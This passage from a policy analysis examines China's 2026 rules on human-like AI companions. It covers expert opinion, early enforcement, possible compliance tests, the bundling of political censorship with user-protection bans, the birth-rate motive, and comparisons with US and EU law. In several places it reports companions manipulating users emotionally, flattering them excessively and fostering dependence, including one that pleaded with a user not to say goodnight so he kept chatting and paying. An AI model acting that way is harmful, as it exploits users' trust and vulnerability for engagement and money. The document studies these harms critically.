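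Other users mainly lost money. On 15 July, 程靓 found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer complaints site. One customer had bought an "AI girlfriend" membership that promised unlimited chat, then learned that only a more expensive membership included it. That is an ordinary false promise and probably a matter for consumer law.

### Chinese experts who support the limits

Most of the Chinese experts quoted in the press welcomed the Measures, usually because they expect AI companions to weaken people's social skills. According to Sixth Tone, Zhang Linghan told China News Weekly that emotional investment in a companion can easily become psychological dependence and leave people less able to resolve conflicts or form deep relationships. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older people are especially likely to become attached to AI because it is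 always available and endlessly patient, and it never disobeys.

Others approve of particular duties. Liu Xiaochun, a professor in Beijing, thinks the system should remind users that they are talking to a machine when they begin to confuse a virtual bond with a real one. Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University supports a comforting reply for ordinary risks and an alert to a chosen contact for serious ones. Chen Liang, a law school dean in Chongqing, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising the time people spend on their apps.

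Zhu Keli, who heads an economic research institute, argued that separating tools from emotional companions would avoid "one-size-fits-all" control. The rules make this distinction, but Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance closed their agent features without trying to apply it to each agent. Users on RedNote also used the phrase "one-size-fits-all" to describe what they had just experienced.

辛艳艳, whose comparison of Chinese and American rules appeared earlier, supports the Measures with reservations. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), she describes users trapped in a closed loop with a companion that only affirms them. But she wants the principles turned into auditable design rules, and a clearer limit on how far platforms may intervene in users' lives.

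The experts' main prediction may turn out to be right, but the evidence for it from trials and surveys is still thin.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under Article 8 is publicly known from the first weeks after 15 July, and it is unclear whether any followed in the autumn. The AlienChat appeal judgment came later, but it was based on the Criminal Law.

Regulators had already acted against AI services under other rules:

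- In December 2025 the internet regulator in Chongqing penalised a platform that lacked the required security and moderation systems and whose chat function had generated prohibited material, as MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports.
- In April 2026 the CAC took action against Maoxiang and two other ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026).
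- In May the CAC's office in a district of Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn from app stores. Southern Metropolis Daily had just reported that EchoMe and similar apps let children skip the minor mode with one tap, produced sexually suggestive chat and charged for intimate scenes. EchoMe had not returned by 21 July.
- In Shanghai the CAC's local office removed 14,000 illegal agents in a campaign that Tian Feng mentions without giving a date.

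Five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC publicised a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) lists AI characters with harmful personas and suggestive replies among the first targets. In the second stage, officials were to check whether children could get out of minor modes and whether those modes contained addictive features such as prompts to send tips. The campaign overlaps with Article 8 of the Measures, which bans content that harms minors, but the newspaper doesn't report that the CAC invoked that article.

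When the newspaper's reporters returned to the app 喵呜小手机 on 15 July, it had added identity checks but still displayed sexualised characters, and it described one character as a 16-year-old girl.

All these actions concerned prohibited content, children, labels or security, which officials can check by using an app on a phone and taking a few screenshots. None is known to have concerned emotional manipulation or dependence among adults. This is to be expected, because those bans require proof of harm to a particular user. Some enforcement may also have gone unreported, since a company that complies after a first warning may never appear in the news.

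### The TC260 standard and what it could test

On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told 郭倩 that supporting standards still had to be drawn up, although TC260 had already called for submissions on one for human-like services. Companies therefore had to start complying before the tests were available. If TC260 worked at the same pace as it did after the 2023 generative AI measures, it would have had a test method ready by about the end of November 2026, but it is unclear how far the committee has got.

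Zhang Linghan thinks the rules are hardest to apply where they lack thresholds. Nobody has set a figure for when an AI has induced addiction, or for how distressed a user must be before the provider has to step in. Other clauses would be much easier to test.

| Clause | A feasible test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice and two-hour reminder (Article 18) | Measure the label's size and contrast, and chat for more than two hours | Whether users take any notice |
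| No virtual partners or relatives for minors (Article 14) | Register as a 15-year-old and look for them | Children who use an adult's account |
| Copying of chat histories (Article 16) | Request a copy and compare it with the original | Whether another app can use it |
| Response to extreme distress (Article 13) | Send scripted messages and check the replies | Distress that users express indirectly |
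| Excessive catering (Article 8, item 5) | Describe quarrels in which the user is at fault and count how often the companion agrees | Damage to the user's relationships |
| Emotional manipulation (Article 8, item 6) | Count emotional appeals made just before a request for payment | Whether the purchase was unreasonable and harmful |

The test for catering would resemble the one Cheng and colleagues ran with Reddit posts, so the method already exists. But a flattering companion could fail the test without breaking the law if it had not damaged anyone's relationships. Regulators could still use a bad score as a reason to investigate, which would be better than waiting for a newspaper to investigate first.

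### The draft rules on digital virtual humans

The CAC's separate rules on digital virtual humans were still a draft in early August 2026, when 陈兵 (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, urged the authorities to bring them into effect soon. The CAC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

陈兵, a law professor at Nankai University, explains that the draft divides duties among technology suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the results. Whoever actually controls the virtual human bears the final responsibility. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 found a similar division of duties missing from the final Measures.

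The draft also forbids modelling a virtual human on a specific person's face or voice without that person's consent. But it may not cover every companion modelled on a real person. 陈兵 defines a digital virtual human as a digital figure that imitates human appearance, and an agent like Yang Shuming's, which had her boyfriend's voice and memories, might have no visible body.

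## Arguments over putting political control and user protection in one list

Article 8 of the final Measures forbids AI companions from promoting separatism and, five items later in the same list, from manipulating users into harmful decisions. The same regulators enforce both bans under the same penalty article, but the bans protect different people from different harms.

### Shared machinery, different victims

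The CAC coordinates enforcement of the whole article. Article 4, in City-Yuwa's translation, also gives a role to the authorities for planning, industry, policing, market regulation, and press and publishing. The national press regulator has been part of the Party's propaganda department since 2018. Under Article 30, the internet, industry and police authorities can all penalise a provider where no other law sets a punishment, so a police department could fine a company for making its users emotionally dependent.

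A provider also files a single security assessment. Under Article 23, the assessment covers both the training data, which must conform to the core socialist values, and how the provider recognises users in crisis and protects children and older people.

The bans differ in whom they protect. The ban on separatist content protects the state, and the ban on defamation protects the person the companion talks about. The bans on manipulation and on encouraging self-harm protect the user. Some bans could protect both the state and the user. For example, a false rumour that a bank is failing might disturb public order and might also lead the user to sell her investments at a loss.

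A reviewer can often spot political content in one message, but manipulation may only become clear over months of chat. User complaints won't reliably expose either, because someone who asked for a joke about the Party has no reason to report it, and someone attached to a manipulative AI companion may defend it.

Consent also ought to count for more where the user is the only person at risk. A user can't agree to defamation on his boss's behalf or waive a ban that exists to protect the state. But a woman who designs a jealous AI boyfriend and enjoys his jealousy may know her own interests better than an official does. Still, she made that choice on the first day, and she may become dependent over the following months, partly because of what the companion tells her. The Measures don't let adults opt out of any of the bans.

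The bans on obscenity and "historical nihilism" are the hardest to justify in a private chat. An adult who asks for such content has consented to it, and if they don't share it, nobody else sees it.

### The official case

Li Qiangzhi's commentary on the draft gives the fullest account of the official reasoning. Li names three aims, none of which concerns the state: human dignity, protection from dependence, and life and health. According to Geopolitechs, Li also thought that dependence could distort the ethics of relations between people and AI, and hoped that well-regulated companions would help build a "warmer" intelligent society.

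Li connected content control with user protection, warning that poor age checks and weak content filtering could endanger vulnerable people's mental health and even their physical safety. This is a good reason to filter pornography out of children's chats and praise of suicide out of everyone's, but it is much harder to see how a ban on belittling the Party's history benefits a lonely user.

According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), a CAC official justified the final Measures more broadly, saying they would foster healthy development while safeguarding national security and the public interest. The official also raised concerns about mental well-being. On this account, political control need not be connected to the user's welfare, because the state is pursuing several purposes through one set of rules.

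A single list of everything a companion must not do is also convenient, because one company usually writes the character's instructions, chooses the filters and keeps the logs. The convenience is limited, though. Latham & Watkins points out that providers must still comply with the earlier rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

### 辛艳艳's case for building values into design

辛艳艳, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the most developed defence of the Chinese approach. She compares the December 2025 draft with the laws of New York and California and concludes that the draft and the state laws start from different ideas of the user.

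American law, as she describes it, treats an AI companion as a neutral tool and its user as a rational adult. The user decides how close the relationship becomes and lives with the consequences. The state makes sure users know they are talking to a machine and steps in only in extreme cases such as suicide. She calls this procedural defence based on individual rational choice.

She thinks this misjudges what companions do to people. A companion responds steadily and without friction, so the user comes to trust and confide in it. The company learns his weak points from what he confides. Over time he may stop questioning the relationship, and other people no longer correct his view of things. His decision to carry on is then weak evidence that the companion is good for him.

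辛艳艳 therefore argues that the law has to apply earlier, to training data and product goals. She describes the user as part of a network of relationships, so she approves of contacting a guardian in a crisis and of banning products that aim to replace social contact. She wants developers to build values into the technology and borrows the term "value sensitive design" from American computer ethics.

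辛艳艳 and colleagues (2026) take this further in the Fudan report *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are We Still Rational People?"). They argue that one-time warnings can't deal with risks that build up over a relationship. They propose "vulnerability governance", which would include continuing protection, designs that allow errors to be corrected, and "protective friction", presumably features that slow users down.

The experiments described earlier support part of this argument. When a companion said it had one more thing to say, people kept talking even though they didn't enjoy the chat more, and some people in the British trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. But these effects were modest. They justify some protection for adults, but they don't show that companions generally destroy people's judgement.

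The argument also supports only half of Article 8. 辛艳艳 treats the political bans as familiar internet law and rests her case on the bans against manipulation, false promises and damage to relationships. Her value-based approach has room for the core socialist values, since somebody has to choose which values to build in. But in value sensitive design, as its American founders developed it, designers are supposed to investigate what the people affected by a technology care about, whereas in China the Party has already chosen the values.

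She acknowledges that people's values vary and conflict, and that providers will struggle to protect users without overriding their choices. She also thinks neither country's approach has been shown to work. In her August interview with Legal Affairs Reference, after the final Measures had taken effect, she still said the balance between autonomy and protection would have to be worked out in practice.

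### Political enforcement in the name of protection

Critics of vague speech laws can appeal to international human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34, from 2011, requires a law that restricts expression to be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and not to give officials unfettered discretion. China has signed but never ratified the treaty that the committee interprets.

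"National honour" and "historical nihilism" would probably fail this test in any law. In a law about AI companions, they also let officials present a political decision as care for users, which outsiders would often find hard to check. In November 2025, a month before the CAC published the draft, Apple removed the gay dating apps Blued and Finka from its Chinese app store on the CAC's orders. If the CAC ordered the removal of a companion app "to protect users", the public might not learn whether the problem was manipulation, sex or politics.

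For the most part, the CAC doesn't need user protection as a pretext for political control, because the 2023 measures already ban most of the same political content in every public chatbot and officials enforce such bans openly. However, Article 8 of the rules for human-like AI also bans historical nihilism and group antagonism, which the 2023 measures don't list, and the rules' title makes these additions easier to miss. Several news reports on the rules mentioned only dependence and children.

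The existing controls affect people's chats. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes companions suddenly changing the subject and users being notified that their messages were blocked. Such an interruption may only be annoying in a romantic story, but it could do real harm to someone who has no one else to confide in.

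### Which risk a company deals with first

Providers must also divide their attention between the two groups of bans. TC260's 2024 test specifies how many political questions companies should ask a model and what share of the answers must pass. No comparable test for manipulation is publicly known. This matters because, according to Singer and Sheehan, such standards are essential to putting the generative AI rules into practice.

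The penalties also give companies more reason to focus on political content than on user protection. Content that incites subversion can lead to a criminal investigation, while the provider of a companion that makes adults dependent without endangering anyone's life risks a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. A manager who can hire one more engineer will probably assign that person to the political filter. Some companies seem to have had similar priorities before the rules existed, since Soul policed its AI boyfriend's chats for sexual jokes but not for sales tactics.

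The duties could sometimes conflict. Suppose the local government has demolished a man's house, and he has spent years petitioning the authorities in Beijing. He tells his AI companion that officials have ruined him and that he wants to die. Article 13 requires the provider to respond to the suicide risk and contact someone who can help. But if a political filter runs first, it might block the message because of the complaint about officials, and the crisis detector may never receive it.

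Engineers can fix this problem by running the crisis detector before the political filter, and a companion can comfort the man without discussing the demolition. TC260 could also write this order into its standard. Supporters of the combined list could fairly add that it helps user protection by putting it alongside bans that providers already take seriously, since the compliance staff and reporting channels already exist. That benefit depends on regulators asking about manipulation, which they have not done in any publicly known action against companion apps.

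Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger-scale threats. Applying this to Article 8 would leave more of its user-protection bans to lawsuits. Judging emotional manipulation requires examining one person's history in depth, which a court can do. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a dependent user may never bring one.

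### Who decides which relationships are healthy

Item 5 protects users' "real" relationships whether or not those relationships are good. A gay man whose parents want him to marry a woman might refuse and tell them that he is happier with his AI boyfriend. His parents may well say that the companion has damaged the family. An official would then have to decide whether the companion had induced dependence or had only given him the confidence to say no.

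Chinese regulators and industry bodies have taken sides in such matters before. In 2017, an association of online video services working under government guidance listed homosexuality among the "abnormal sexual relationships" that programmes must not show. The Measures do not repeat that language, but the terms "group antagonism" and "core socialist values" give officials wide discretion.

Other critics think the rules overlook why people want companions. Rose Luqiu, who teaches journalism at Hong Kong Baptist University, told the New York Times that AI apps give women a relatively safe space and emotional support that many find hard to get from men. Hong Shen, who studies Chinese and American AI users at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulating the apps is "just treating a symptom" and pointed to gender norms and isolation in big cities.

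The objection about causes is sound, but it doesn't rule out treating symptoms too. A woman may turn to an AI companion because men have treated her badly, and the companion may still exploit her. 辛艳艳 would presumably answer the objection about choice by saying that relationships are part of a person's welfare, so a law that ignores them protects people badly. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) quotes Yolanda Ma, an AI governance expert, who describes Chinese regulation as traditionally paternalistic and pre-emptive. She also thinks these rules tried to balance the interests of companies, users and the guardians of minors.

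One change to the draft suggests that the regulators gave some weight to users' choices. The draft let guardians demand the deletion of a child's chat history. Geopolitechs objected that a parent could erase years of conversations that a 16-year-old saw as her only outlet, and asked how the law would respect her own decisions. The final text dropped this power, as 辛艳艳 notes, but it also barred users of that age from having a virtual partner.

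Every law that protects users from an AI companion contains some view of what is good for them, so the important question is how people can contest that view. A Chinese company can challenge a fine in court, but courts can't annul a departmental rule, and the CAC didn't have to publish the comments it received. A user who thinks item 5 rests on a mistaken view of his life has few ways to object.

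### The birth-rate claim

Many people suspect that the government's real aim is to protect marriage. Fu quotes Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu who doesn't want children, as saying that the authorities ban any app that engages women so much that they don't give birth. TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships* explains the timing of the rules by saying that "not enough babies are being born", but calls this only a likely factor.

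Matt Sheehan, co-author of the Carnegie analysis, makes a more careful version of the argument. Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* repeats his comment to the Wall Street Journal that officials dislike the idea of chatbots taking people out of the "marriage market". He imagined a future in which 15 million Chinese women call a chatbot their partner and therefore have no children. He said officials also feared addiction and other social problems. Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, also describes officials as worried that satisfying AI relationships could discourage marriage.

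China's shrinking population and the government's efforts to raise births make the claim plausible. The population fell in 2025 for the fourth year running, and the birth rate reached a record low. The government pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, and in January 2026 it began charging value-added tax on contraceptives. Item 5 and the ban on aiming to replace social contact would both suit a campaign to promote marriage.

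AI companions are also popular enough to attract official attention. UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney's website, cites an April survey of people aged 18 to 40 by Tencent's research institute. More than 70% of users had formed an emotional connection with an AI companion. For subjects that are hard to talk about, 56% turned to AI and 14.4% preferred a person. But an emotional connection need not be romantic, and the figures don't show that anyone gave up marriage because of one.

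The text of the Measures counts against the claim. It never mentions marriage or births. It bans virtual partners only for people under 18, while the legal age for marriage is 20 for women and 22 for men. Adults of childbearing age may keep their AI boyfriends under the Measures, although companies closed many of them. If the government wanted to push young women back into dating, restricting virtual partners for adults would have made more sense. Article 6 also encourages human-like AI in childcare and in companionship for the elderly.

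Officials have also given other reasons. Li's three aims concerned dignity, dependence and safety, and Xinhua (2026) presented the rules as a response to emotional dependency and other risks. The Chinese government promotes childbirth openly, so it would have had little need to hide that motive here. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fu that the psychological risks seen in the United States gave China a strong incentive to tighten its rules. Those risks explain the crisis duties and the protection of minors much better than the birth rate does.

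The rules would probably do little to raise births. One of the women in the New York Times report had never been on a date, and another said she had no time or energy for dating. Taking away their companions wouldn't change either fact. By March 2026, monthly downloads of Xingye and Maoxiang had already fallen by about 95% from their peak the year before, although Shen thinks some users had moved to general-purpose chatbots. Worry about marriage may have made officials more receptive to item 5, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main reason for the Measures.

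### How California, New York and the EU protect users

Other governments have regulated AI companions without adding political bans, so there is no technical need to combine user protection with political control. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law apply specifically to companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act covers AI in general and prohibits certain kinds of manipulation. All of the provisions in this table were in force by late 2026.

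| | China's final Measures | California's SB 243 | New York's law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Manipulation and dependence | Restricted for users of all ages | No ban | No ban | Bans manipulation and exploitation of vulnerability where significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Reminders every three hours, limits on sexual content | No special rules | Age counts as a vulnerability |
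| Suicide risk | Calming reply, intervention, call to an emergency contact | Referral to crisis services, published procedures | Referral to crisis services | No specific duty for companions |
| Notice that it is an AI | All users | Known minors, and anyone whom the chatbot could reasonably mislead | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users, unless it is obvious |
| Main enforcer | CAC and other departments | Injured users, through lawsuits | State attorney general | National authorities |
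| Financial penalty | Up to 200,000 yuan | Actual damages or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is higher | Up to US$15,000 a day | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force since | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 2 February 2025 for the bans |

The last duty in California's law takes effect in July 2027, when companies must start reporting each year to the state's suicide prevention office on how often they referred users to crisis services. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to disclose that they aren't human. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* mentions this EU deadline alongside the Chinese rules.

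California's SB 243 restricts sexual material that companion chatbots may show minors and requires companies to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Both rules protect the person using the chatbot. If China limited Article 8 to bans that protect users, the bans on encouraging self-harm and on harmful content for children would stay, but the bans on historical nihilism and damage to national honour would have to move elsewhere.

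#### Where China's protection goes further

The man whose companion begged him not to say goodnight is an adult, knows that he is talking to software, and isn't suicidal, so California's and New York's laws give him almost no protection. The EU's bans probably don't protect him either, because they require significant harm, and forty minutes and 30 yuan don't amount to that. Geopolitechs overlooks this requirement when it says that a companion designed to hook its users would clearly be illegal in the EU. In China, by contrast, Article 19 probably forbids the companion to keep him talking.

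China also requires companies to complete a security assessment before launching a companion, show adults a reminder after two hours, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive chats. The American laws include none of these requirements, although California's general privacy law gives users some control over their data.

American lawmakers considered going further. SB 243, as State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, would have stopped companies from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. 辛艳艳 recounts that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction didn't yet justify government intervention. Lawmakers dropped the clause, along with a requirement for independent audits that business and technology associations had opposed as expensive and of doubtful benefit.

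China's protection is weaker in other respects. New York's maximum penalty would exceed China's highest fine, roughly US$30,000, on the third day of a violation. California requires companies to publish their suicide-prevention procedures, while Chinese providers send their assessments to an official. The Measures also give injured users no new right to sue, so those who want compensation have to rely on general law.

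#### Free speech and strong protection

Strong user protection and political control may both come from a state that faces few limits on regulating speech. 辛艳艳's account of American law gives this idea some support. She cites court decisions that treat computer code and the way platforms arrange content as protected speech, and argues that these rulings make it hard for lawmakers to regulate the design of AI products.

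The Character.AI case suggests that the obstacle may be smaller. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that those words were speech, and she allowed the defective-design claims to proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. But an American court was, at least temporarily, willing to examine how a companion chatbot's design had affected a user, without having any power to punish the chatbot's political content.

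The EU is further evidence that user protection can be separated from political control. It protects freedom of expression and still bans harmful manipulation, with far larger fines than China's. Its bans apply only above a high threshold of harm, but lawmakers could lower that threshold for AI companions without adding rules on national honour.

Moving the political bans into another regulation would do little to change what an AI companion may tell its user in China, because the 2023 measures would still apply. Assessing user protection separately would change more, because providers would have to submit evidence about manipulation and dependence by itself. Officials couldn't then pass over that evidence in a report that also covers ideology in the training data.
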